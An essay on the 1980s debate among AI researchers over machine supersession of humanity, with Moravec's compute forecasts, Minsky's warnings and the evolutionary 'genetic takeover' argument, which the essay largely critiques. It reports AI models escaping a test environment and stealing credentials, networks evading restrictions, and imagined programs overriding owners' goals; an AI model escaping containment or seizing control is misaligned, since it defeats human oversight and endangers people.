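# Should Machines Supersede Us? The 1980s Debate Among AI Researchers and Its Successors

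## What was the dispute, and why did AI researchers take it seriously in the 1980s?

The debate over machine supersession is about what would happen to humanity if people built machines more capable than themselves, and whether people should welcome the outcome. Supersession means that machines replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth and the ones in control, whether or not humans die out. Writers had raised the prospect since the nineteenth century. In the late 1970s and 1980s, a few researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to expect their own field to bring it about, possibly within their lifetimes, and they disagreed sharply about it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to it. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that nobody could prevent it. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, condemned the idea,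 and Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, came to expect that it would split humanity. People still make the same arguments in 2026, and the view that machines should, or may rightly, take humanity's place is now called successionism.

### Three separate claims

The participants often ran together three claims that need quite different arguments:

- Superhuman machine intelligence is coming, meaning machines that outperform the best humans at practically all intellectual work. This is a forecast about technology.
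- Nobody can stop it. This is a claim about governments, companies and competition between them.
- It would be good if the machines took over. This is a judgement of value.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. Someone may expect superhuman machines within decades yet think a treaty could prevent them. A sceptic may doubt that such machines are possible and still think no government could stop people from trying to build them. Someone else may believe that machines would make splendid heirs to the Earth but expect frightened humans to forbid the research.

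Moravec argued for all three within a few pages of *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He based the forecast on the growth of computer power. He argued that nobody could stop it because of competition. If the United States alone halted technological development, it would succumb to Soviet arms or to the economies of its trading partners. He then added that if the whole human race gave up progress, it would almost certainly go extinct in the long run, from a virus, an asteroid or some other accident. This last argument is a reason to think stopping would be bad rather than impossible, and a reader can accept the point about competition without accepting the one about extinction.

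How much humans stood to lose also varied between statements. Replacement is the stronger form of supersession, in which biological humans disappear and machines remain. In the 1978 essay, Moravec wrote that humans "will not necessarily become fewer", only that the machines would multiply faster. In 1995 he told Charles Platt of *Wired* that the machines would "render us extinct in our present form", and he called this the best thing we could hope for. Elon University keeps the extinction remark in its archive of predictions.

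Strong AI is the thesis that running the right computation is enough to produce a mind, including consciousness. Critics such as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejected it. A person can reject strong AI and still expect machines to supersede humans, because a machine without consciousness might still plan and invent better than any human. But the thesis matters a great deal to whether a machine that surpassed humans would be a fit successor.

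### Forerunners

The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, made most of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. He wrote that humans were "creating our own successors" and would in time find themselves "the inferior race"; as IFLScience quotes him, they had already raised a race of beings "beyond our power to destroy". He expected the machines to supersede humans without replacing them, because they would not need to wipe humans out. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), when he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". The science fiction writer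 Arthur C. Clarke was more willing to welcome it. In a 1964 BBC interview recounted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026), he said that people should consider it a privilege "to be stepping stones to higher things". A year later, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the forecast its standard form. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

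### AI around 1980

The machines of the time gave a mixed impression. A chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977. In August 1978 it won one game and drew another against the chess master David Levy, who had bet ten years earlier that no computer would beat him within a decade. Levy won the match and the bet, though by less than he expected. At MIT, a program called MACSYMA did algebra and calculus, in many ways better than most people with experience in those fields. Other programs could follow spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, or judge from a picture whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

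Moving about a room was far harder. Moravec spent much of the 1970s on the Stanford cart, a robot the size of a card table that carried a television camera and was controlled by a computer over radio. According to his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), the cart rolled one metre, stopped, took pictures, and waited ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed them before rolling another metre. An indoor course of 20 metres took about five hours. Outdoors, the cart avoided two obstacles but hit a third, partly because the shadows moved during the run. This was the state of the art, according to the caption to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*.

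Most AI researchers in the 1980s did not expect superhuman machines soon. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, because the optimism of the 1960s had failed so visibly. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was in "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, such as configuring orders for computers. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

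Yet few people in the field thought the goal impossible. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec's doctorate, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". He held that computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. If he was right, there was no trend to extrapolate, because nobody can predict when new ideas will arrive. Moravec thought the field lacked computing power, and the price of computing power was falling at a steady rate. He could therefore put a date on supersession, which gave those who believed him a reason to take the subject seriously.

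### Moravec's estimate

He set out the calculation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) and again in *The Endless Frontier*. Both essays compare the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second.

Moravec's first comparison uses eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye delivers as a million-pixel image, and the eye can process about ten such images a second. The retina performs simple operations on the whole image, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. If it computes as densely as the retina, it can apply a thousand operations to each image, or 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 operations a second. A carefully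 hand-written program on the PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to perform one. By this estimate, the visual system is 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the PDP-10. Moravec divided this figure by ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded the result down to 100,000.

(The later essay reaches the same 100,000 by a shakier path. There the cortex performs 10,000 operations a second "or 3 million an hour", and the computer 30 an hour. But 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour. The missing factor of ten happens to equal the discount that he had granted openly in the earlier essay.)

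His other comparison covers the whole brain. He measured "compute power" by the number of different states a device can move to in one step. If there are N equally likely next states and a step takes time t, then

compute power = log₂ N / t

in bits per second. Suppose that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change a thousand times a second. Then N is 2 to the power of 40 billion, its logarithm is 40 billion, and dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 40 trillion bits per second. For the PDP-10, an instruction could combine one of 2⁵ commands with one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 27 bits each microsecond, or 27 million bits per second, which Moravec cut to about 10 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The ratio is 4 million, and he called it "about a million".

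The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so a 100,000-fold gap for vision also implies a million-fold gap for the whole brain, and Moravec took the agreement between the two estimates as support. Without his rounding, the estimates are 1.6 million and 4 million, which is still close for figures this rough. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The compute-power measure counts how many states a device can reach, whether or not it does anything useful, so 40 billion switches flipping at random a thousand times a second would score as high as a human brain. The vision estimate rests on the guess that the cortex works like a thicker retina.

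Errors of this kind have a fairly small effect on the predicted date for the hardware. Moravec found that the price of an electronic switch had fallen by a factor of ten every five years since 1950, so if his estimate for the brain was wrong by a factor of ten, his date would be wrong by five years. The programs were a larger source of uncertainty. Moravec argued that intelligence could not depend on some wildly improbable step, because octopuses, birds and mammals had each evolved a fair degree of it separately. He also drew a parallel between the roughly equal intervals separating the first neurons, worms, early vertebrates and humans, and the thirty-year intervals between electronic switching (1920), electronic computers (1950) and "semi-intelligent machines" (1980). The next interval would end in 2010. The biological evidence is a decent reason to think that intelligence is not a freak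 accident, but the parallel with technology is only suggestive, because nothing in it explains why the two sequences should follow the same pattern.

### How the dates moved

Moravec revised his forecasts for three decades and recorded many of the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The entries below for 1974, 1988 and 2004 come from it. Those for 1999 come from two versions of an article, the one Scientific American published as *Rise of the Robots* and the copy on Moravec's site.

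| Forecast made | Capacity of the brain | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| 1978, first essay | 40 trillion bits a second | Enough processors for a human equivalent, for a million dollars | In about ten years |
| 1978, second essay | 40 trillion bits a second | Enough power at great cost, then cheaply; "truly smart machines" | In a decade, then by 2000; 2010 |
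| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | A $10,000 computer with that capacity | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1995 | – | Robots as smart as people | 2040 |
| 1999 | 100 trillion instructions a second | Machines that match or begin to rival human intellect | 2040 or 2050 |
| 2004 | 100 trillion operations a second | A $1,000 personal computer with that capacity | About 2030 |

The record looks poor partly because the entries do not all describe the same event. Between 1978 and 1995 the predicted date moved about fifty years later, three times as fast as the calendar moved forward. In 1974 Moravec imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. By 1988 he was asking when similar computing power would fit in a machine that cost $10,000. A few billion dollars is several hundred thousand times as much, and if the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, that difference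 accounts for more than 25 years. His higher estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for another five. Most of the delay between 1974 and 1988 therefore comes from his changed assumption about who would pay.

The hardware forecasts held up fairly well. In 1978 Moravec predicted that a ten-million-dollar computer would have enough power for a human mind by the start of the twenty-first century. He reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 estimate for the whole brain. No human-level mind appeared on that machine or any other of the period. Moravec said this was because such computers were not available for robotics. Still, the result counts against the view that sufficient computing power promptly brings intelligence, and it lends some support to McCarthy's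 side of the argument.

Of Moravec's forecasts, people now remember the one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Dan Kagan-Kans visited him for *New York* magazine in July 2026, and Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans* describes the interview as Moravec's first with any reporter in years. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the profile, says the book predicted human-level AI for 2028, though Moravec's own 2004 summary mentions only computing power. Asked whether the prediction still stood, he replied that things were more or less on track and that it would not take so long. He now passes the time talking with ChatGPT on his tablet about nuclear power and spaceships, whereas the programs of 1978 could handle a hundred spoken words. Also in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment,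 found a weakness in a network and obtained stolen credentials. TechRadar reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. That is close to Moravec's 1988 forecast and a decade earlier than his 1995 one.

Kagan-Kans judges that Moravec's method was crude but his prediction was accurate. That seems about right, except that Moravec was wrong about how it would happen. He expected engineers to design a separate module by hand for each ability. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec thought they were a dead end. The systems that showed he was right to stress computing power are neural networks, which learn their abilities from data.

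The estimate is evidence about when such machines might arrive, but it does not bear on whether a takeover by them would be good. Moravec needed other premises to welcome one, chiefly the evolutionary argument that machines would carry human culture further than human bodies could. The estimate also does not show that the process is unstoppable, although in the 2026 interview he went straight on to say that people would have to make way for the machines, since neural networks were already getting around the restrictions placed on them. A person could accept every figure in the 1978 essays and conclude that the research ought to stop while there was still time.

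## How did AI researchers in the 1980s divide over being surpassed?

In the summer of 1984 Nils Nilsson, a senior scientist at the research institute SRI International, wrote in *AI Magazine* that many AI scientists expected machines to equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". Robert Park, a reader in Ohio, shared this prediction with friends who did not work with computers. He reported in *Letters to the Editor* (1984) that they typically responded that the scientists had been watching too much television. Park agreed with his friends. He thought a machine would probably never learn a language as a small child does, by listening and watching, and he doubted that machines would do original AI research. Nilsson replied that he would not want to bet on such barriers holding.

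Nilsson's "many" seems to conflict with Muehlhauser's conclusion that few experts of the time discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Both may be right, since people often believe things they see no reason to write about. The researchers who did discuss human-level AI mostly agreed that it was coming, but they disagreed about what would happen to people afterwards.

### Minsky changes his emphasis

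Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, approached the question in several ways over fifteen years. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck quotes his reply to people who wanted researchers to work on poverty and famine instead. He said that a certain number of people ought to worry about whether AI would be a huge disaster or "one of the best events in the universe", and that those few might be the only ones able to help when the disaster came decades later. His argument rests on the size of the stakes, so it applies even if people don't know which outcome is more likely.

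Minsky had little patience with doubts about whether machines could think at all. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he disputed the common belief that a computer could only imitate thought superficially. Two years later he described what the disaster might look like, in an afterword to a new edition of *True Names* (1981), a novella by the mathematician and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In the story, a team at the US National Security Agency writes a program to protect computer systems, then abandons the project and accidentally leaves a copy running. The copy grows along with the networks it runs on until it is protecting the system from everyone, including the system's owners.

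Minsky's argument in the afterword starts from convenience. He expected programmers to stop spelling out procedures and simply tell very large programs what they wanted, leaving the programs to work out how to do it. He saw three dangers in this:

- People rarely have clear, unmixed wishes to pass on, though they like to think they do.
- The more freedom a servant has in choosing the means, the more likely it is to misinterpret the goal, and the owner may find out too late to turn back.
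- People would be tempted to build programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly to save the effort of working out their own desires. With such machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

He called the last of these the ultimate risk. The same warning appears in Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), where he added that the machines' goals might be "allegedly benevolent".

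His illustrations all come from fiction, such as Jack Williamson's robots that protect people from themselves, but the argument would hold without them. He asserted without much support that a small mistake would go uncorrected, and the argument depends on this claim. One possible objection is that a program which improves gradually would show its faults while it was still weak enough to switch off. Minsky's point about owners who notice too late partly answers this, but it would need an explanation of why the faults would stay hidden.

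Minsky's afterword does not suggest that researchers should stop. He thought the machines mainly lacked knowledge. Hardware no longer seemed to him much of an obstacle, because a million bits of memory had cost a million dollars in 1960 and by then cost about a hundred. His view of what AI still needed was closer to McCarthy's than to Moravec's.

A decade later, Minsky (1994) did not repeat the warning. He answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then attach devices to their brains, and eventually replace every part of the brain, making themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because the question assumes an "us" and a "them". Such minds might think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would feel about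 as long as a year.

This is a reasonable answer for people who turn into machines one part at a time. But Minsky also discusses building entirely new minds, and asks how many there should be, what they should know and who should decide. He uses Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for the machines in general, which obscures an important difference between the two cases. Someone who has replaced her own neurons can fairly say that nobody has displaced her, but a newly built mind with its own motives is the kind of machine that worried Minsky in 1984. He gave no reason in 1994 to think that designing one safely had become easier.

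Minsky also presented his ideas to several audiences and polled them informally. At least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, but his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He found the general attitude worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. Comparing lecture audiences with the lecturer's own friends provides only weak evidence, but it suggests that the future Minsky's circle saw as a rescue appealed less to people outside it.

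### Fjermedal's interviews

The journalist Grant Fjermedal recorded much of the decade's boldest talk in *The Tomorrow Makers* (1986). According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he spent many hours with robotics researchers at Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. He told the Associated Press reporter Michael Hirsh that people at all the major centres in the United States and Japan took Moravec's ideas seriously.

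Hirsh (1987), in *Computerized immortality*, repeated the MIT computer scientist Gerald Sussman's remark to Fjermedal that people would soon be able to live on in computers, since a machine can last forever and "you can always make backups". Sussman was afraid that he belonged to the last generation to die, though some of his students might survive a little longer. His remarks concern copies of people, so they don't show what he thought of machines that weren't copies of anyone. A person could easily long to be copied and still dread such machines.

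Fjermedal also interviewed Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, which built computers with many processors working at once. In a later interview published by Edge, Hillis called a device that will talk to you "the Holy Grail of engineering for the last few thousand years". That is a reason to want to build a mind, but it leaves open whether Hillis would be content for the mind to take over.

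Allen Newell, a founder of AI and a colleague of Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, was more guarded. He told Hirsh that little stood in the way of intelligent machines, but that moving a human mind into one was a different problem. Engineers might create intelligence without capturing the biological circumstances that had made a particular person's mind. If Newell was right, machines could surpass people who had no way to join them, a much bleaker prospect than Sussman's.

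John McCarthy's response to Moravec's book suggests that researchers could take its ideas seriously without believing them all. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) advised Harvard University Press to publish the book because it had many interesting ideas. He expected that most readers, like himself, would find some of them convincing and others not.

Fjermedal's book is also a poor guide to how common each view was. He gave the first five chapters to Moravec and his protégés. A reader's review, also titled *The Tomorrow Makers*, says that he paid unusual attention to students, who spoke more boldly than their teachers. According to the review, a professor might say that something could happen someday, while a student would say that it was going to happen and that he would do it.

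McCorduck's interviews have their own slant. She was a friend of several of the field's founders, and in *This Could Be Important* (2019) she describes how she slowly moved from friendly scepticism to believing that AI was inevitable. Edward Fredkin complained to her that colleagues got annoyed when he raised the dangers, and that some agreed with him but thought it a disservice to say so in public. If he described them fairly, books and interviews would miss some worried researchers as well as indifferent ones.

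Another reason for caution is that many of the enthusiasts hoped to benefit. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints a recollection by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks of a talk that Pattie Maes, his former postdoctoral student, gave in 1993. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their consciousness into silicon. She plotted the date each of them gave against the year that person would turn seventy, and the two matched every time. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, though a convenient forecast can still come true. Sussman's remark doesn't fit the pattern, because he expected to miss his chance.

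### Jastrow, Michie and Waltz

Robert Jastrow, a physicist from outside AI who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was one of the most enthusiastic about machines surpassing humans. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), he argued that human evolution was nearly over and that silicon-based intelligence would be the next stage of life. He imagined a scientist moving the contents of his mind into a computer and so escaping the weaknesses of the body. Like Moravec, Jastrow based his argument on the growth of computing power, but he had much less experience of how hard it was to write programs that used that power intelligently.

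Donald Michie, who pioneered AI research at Edinburgh, was concerned with keeping machines understandable. In *The Creative Computer* (1984), he and the journalist Rory Johnston argued that programs should reason in steps that people can follow, because operators who cannot follow a machine's reasoning cannot tell when it is going wrong. On this view, a machine might surpass its users' knowledge and still remain under their control. But the requirement gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the best reasoning becomes too complex for people to follow, they have to choose between a machine they understand and a better one they don't, and competition would push them towards the better one.

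Michie also ran the 1972 survey of computer scientists, in which he asked about dates and about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. He reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The sample was small and the survey came several years before the arguments of the 1980s, so it cannot show what researchers thought by then. But it suggests that more than a handful of eccentrics had already considered the possibility.

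David Waltz, a colleague of Hillis at Thinking Machines, gave a more measured forecast in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988). He believed people could achieve AI, perhaps within their lifetimes, but only with ideas and hardware quite different from those of the ordinary digital computer. He agreed with Moravec that the machines of the day were inadequate, and with McCarthy that the field still needed new ideas.

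The table shows each person's position on whether supersession is coming, whether anyone can stop it and whether it would be good. A dash means that the person took no position in the statements described above.

| | Coming? | Unstoppable? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Yes, at no stated date | – | Disaster or triumph (1979); dangerous if careless (1984); yes, as "our children" (1994) |
| Nilsson | Would not bet against it | – | Yes, if people share the income |
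| Sussman | Copying of minds, soon after his own lifetime | – | Yes, for those who live on as copies |
| Newell | Little stands in the way | – | – |
| McCarthy | In 5 to 500 years | – | – |
| Jastrow | Yes | Implied, as the next stage of evolution | Yes |
| Michie | – | People can keep control of programs they understand | Useful on that condition |
| Waltz | Perhaps within a lifetime | – | – |

The middle column is nearly empty. Moravec and Fredkin discussed at length whether anyone could stop the machines, but the others mostly did not address the question. Readers of *AI Magazine* did raise it in an argument about jobs.

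### Jobs and the "Frankenstein Anxiety"

Nilsson's article was about employment. He expected AI and other technologies to provide, with little human help, "whatever level of goods and services we decide we need". He expected mass unemployment to follow, and thought people would welcome it if society could work out how to distribute income and make good use of free time.

*Letters to the Editor* carried several objections to Nilsson's argument. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of automation many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, and asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate. Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida suspected that the discontented would be the people still at work, surrounded by neighbours who no longer had to work. Nilsson replied to Drager that workers faced a rigged election if they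 could only choose between automating, which would take their job and income, and keeping a dull job. He wanted to add a third choice, in which the factory automates and the extra output pays for an income that does not depend on work.

Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht did not believe that machines would compete with the whole range of human abilities, but he still expected enormous unemployment, so he asked whether anyone could slow the technology down. A government could try taxes and regulation, he wrote, but its industries would then fall behind those of other countries, and unemployment might end up even higher. This is Moravec's argument from competition applied to ordinary factories, but Schopman concluded from it that solutions were possible only by mutual agreement between countries. Anyone who calls supersession unstoppable therefore has to show that countries could not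 stop it together, as well as that no country could stop it alone.

None of the five correspondents asked who would be in charge. If machines surpassed human mental abilities, they could manage companies and advise governments as well as make goods. In writing "we decide we need," Nilsson assumed that people would go on deciding. He may have been right, but whether machines would supersede people depends on that assumption, and the correspondents moved on to wages without examining it.

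Much the same happened when the profession discussed public fears. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed a panel discussion from the field's main American conference in 1984. One panelist, M. Mitchell Waldrop, a writer for *Science* magazine, had just come from a seminar run by the novelist Isaac Asimov, where people from all walks of life spent several days drafting a "human impact statement" for AI. Most of them did not distinguish AI from computers in general. Waldrop sorted their fears into three groups, including the "1984 Big Brother Anxiety" about surveillance and lost freedom and the "Modern Times Anxiety" about becoming a cog in a vast machine.

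Waldrop used the term "Frankenstein Anxiety" for "the fear of being replaced, of becoming superfluous", and of ending up out of a job and on the street. The fear he described was mostly of unemployment, although the name suggests a creature that turns on its maker. He thought it had some basis and urged researchers to address the issue early. If people expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he said, they could reasonably expect AI researchers to care about the human effects of their work.

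The researchers on the panel worried instead that their machines would soon disappoint everyone. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which the Pentagon's and Japan's big computing projects failed, every startup collapsed and the funding disappeared, a prospect some were already calling the "AI Winter". His Yale colleague Roger Schank dismissed the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant" and said the opinion of big business mattered far more. Schank also recalled a friend warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had thought then that he could do it all in ten years, but now he was not sure fifty would be enough. Researchers with this worry had little reason to spend a conference on what would happen when machines surpassed people.

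Christianity Today's *Ramifications of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Moravec caused perhaps the greatest stir at a three-day symposium at Yale in the mid-1980s, with a vision of superintelligent beings that replace humans. He also suggested that a machine programmed to recognise a dangerous drop might feel fear at the top of a staircase. Joseph Mellichamp, who directed an AI laboratory at the University of Alabama, held that a machine's intelligence and consciousness differed in kind from a person's.

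The Oxford philosopher John Lucas instead pressed Moravec on morality, asking how a scientist who could give a computer awareness and emotions should treat it. Lucas asked whether Moravec could be prosecuted for programming a machine to feel terror and then frightening it to measure the result. If so, the makers of such machines would have duties to them long before the machines could take over.

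## Is takeover by machines the next step in evolution, and would that make it good?

Moravec welcomed the machines partly because he thought humanity would otherwise go extinct sooner or later. The rest of his case was about inheritance. He sketched it in the last part of his 1978 essay and presented it at a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos National Laboratory in September 1987. The talk appeared in print as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), and by then he had also put the argument near the start of *Mind Children*. It has five steps:

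1. Living things pass information to their descendants. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly all of it.
2. Animals that learn can also pass information on by example and teaching. In humans this other inheritance, culture, has become vast, and it sits outside the genes in brains, libraries and computers.
3. Culture still needs human bodies, but machines do a growing share of the work of storing it and keeping it going.
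4. Sooner or later machines will be able to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help.
5. From then on culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and it no longer needs human biology.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the replacement of humans by machines a genetic takeover, meaning that one carrier of inherited information displaces another. He wrote that human DNA would then be "out of a job".

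Nothing in these steps explains why people should dwindle. They might survive alongside the machines, as bacteria do alongside us. In 1978 Moravec offered an economic reason. Even machines no cleverer than people would cost less to build and keep, would never tire, and could work where keeping a person alive is very expensive, above all in space. They could also work as engineers and design better machines. He expected the first societies in space to contain both people and machines. But the societies with the most machines per person would expand fastest, because they would spend less on air, gravity and decoration. The people in them would become a "parasitic drag", and in the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

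A ratio can approach zero while both numbers grow, as Moravec acknowledged in *The Endless Frontier*. So the economic argument supports supersession but doesn't establish replacement, for which Moravec needed something more. In 1995 he described to Platt, in *Superhumanism*, how a company with robots in space might go bankrupt and leave the robots to carry on unsupervised. The robots compete, use up the nearby matter and sunlight, and eventually turn to the Earth. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that. He gave his projection of the future at least even odds, but the bankruptcy is one possible scenario and doesn't follow from the five steps.

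### How strong are the steps?

Moravec thought that genetic and cultural evolution were essentially the same process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best, and combine successes from different lines. Culture is faster because people can predict some results and share what they learn. He also explained why both tend to build complicated things in layers. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each of which can be one of two kinds. Finding the best version may mean trying 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. If a designer builds three modules of ten parts each, the search takes 3 × 2¹⁰ trials, or 3,072, plus a few more to fit the modules together. The result is probably worse than the best of the billion, but the designer finds it far sooner. Life built up from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and engineers build up from components to circuits to computers.

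The step from genes to culture has some recent support. Waring and Wood argue that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture, partly because culture lets people adapt more quickly. According to Nautilus, they say genetic change takes decades to centuries, while culture can act within days or years. They think this shift could be driving a transition like the one that produced multicellular life. But animals are still made of cells, so people could likewise come to depend on culture for nearly everything and still be what culture is made of.

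Other researchers doubt that culture can get free of genes. *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, a blog post, describes a paper that reaches this conclusion using the Price equation, a general formula for how traits spread. The intuition is that people whose culture leads them to have no children leave no descendants, so over time selection favours whatever makes people resist such a culture. This limits culture only while it depends on people having children. The limit disappears once machines can look after themselves, so the dispute is really about Moravec's fourth step.

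That step combines three abilities, and the machines of the 1980s were much closer to some than to others. J. Doyne Farmer, the Los Alamos physicist who gave the workshop's closing summary, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, later noted in *Artificial Life* (1990) that factories already made Macintosh computers with virtually no human intervention. They also described a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and use it to make spare parts and copies of themselves. According to the study, 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start the process.

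In *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, Yaeger (1987) complained that all the simulations of evolution shown there required the programmer to specify every available gene beforehand. Nothing could evolve that the programmer had not provided for, and nobody at the workshop could suggest a way around this. Moravec was therefore extrapolating from machines that could not yet evolve in the sense his argument required when he announced that a takeover was under way.

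### The clay theory

Moravec took his model from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow who also spoke at the workshop. Cairns-Smith wanted to explain how life began. DNA and RNA are complicated molecules, and it is hard to see how either could have formed before there was anything alive to make it. He proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals.

Clay crystals grow in water that contains the right minerals. They break, and each piece can grow again. Every crystal has defects, and if the pieces reproduce the pattern of defects, the pattern is a simple kind of gene. Some patterns might make a crystal grow faster or help it stay put when water runs over it, and those would become more common. Small organic molecules stick to clay, and some of them might help it grow, so clays that gathered or made useful molecules would spread too. Eventually one of these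 molecules, perhaps RNA, became able to copy itself without the clay. It stored information far more efficiently than the clay and took over. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffold builders use to put up a stone arch and then take away.

Few biologists accepted the theory. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects popular science writers' comments on it. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals pass on their defects. They added that even if crystals do this, clay might never have become complex enough to produce RNA. The physicist Paul Davies agreed that there was very little experimental evidence but thought the principle of genetic takeover was sound. *The Origin of Life* similarly holds that takeovers probably happened, whether or not the first genes were clay.

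Moravec relies only on the principle of takeover, so his argument does not depend on the clay theory being true. Richard Dawkins, who liked Cairns-Smith's theory, made a similar suggestion in *The Blind Watchmaker*. He wrote that if a new takeover was beginning, computers might lead it and leave DNA far behind. The comparison also shows how a takeover could happen without anyone intending it. In Cairns-Smith's theory, each new organic molecule spreads because it helps the clay. People likewise build each new computer because it is useful to them, and they need not want the final result or even notice it coming.

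In other ways the comparison works against Moravec. If clay did come first, it left no trace in modern organisms, as Dawkins pointed out in *The Selfish Gene*. DNA does not preserve the old patterns of defects. Moravec, by contrast, wrote that the machines could, and for their own benefit probably should, take along "everything we consider important", including the information in our minds and genes. On the clay model, the machines would keep the parts of human culture that helped them maintain and copy themselves. They would presumably keep metallurgy, but it is much less clear that they would keep lullabies. If old knowledge proved useful to them, they would have a reason to keep records of people, but that would not be a reason to keep people alive.

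Unlike people, clay also cannot see what is coming. Moravec stresses human foresight at the end of *Mind Children*, where he says that evolution has given us partial sight and that we can use it to guide what happens next. If so, people would choose whether to let machines take over, and the history of crystals can't settle that choice. (Whether people could decline in practice, with rivals racing ahead, is a separate question.) Clay also had nothing to lose, since nobody is worse off when a crystal dissolves. Even if the theory is entirely correct, we can't infer from it whether those who are displaced should mind.

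### What makes it welcome?

The New Atlantis article *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* finds it more remarkable that these researchers advocate the end of humanity than that they predict it. Moravec moves very quickly from prediction to advocacy. He says that our cultural but not genetic descendants will inherit the universe, then remarks that this "may not be as bad as it sounds" and asks whether we shouldn't be happy to see our culture become as capable as possible.

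Moravec faces the is–ought gap here. The claim that machine takeover would continue evolution describes what would happen. To conclude that we should welcome it, which is a value judgement, he needs a further premise about what is good. There are several candidates, and he never says clearly which one he is relying on.

He might complete the argument by holding that whatever evolution favours is better, but that's a terrible premise. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that reaches cattle and other grazing animals by infecting an ant and making it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke is very well adapted, but nobody thinks the world would improve if flukes replaced their hosts.

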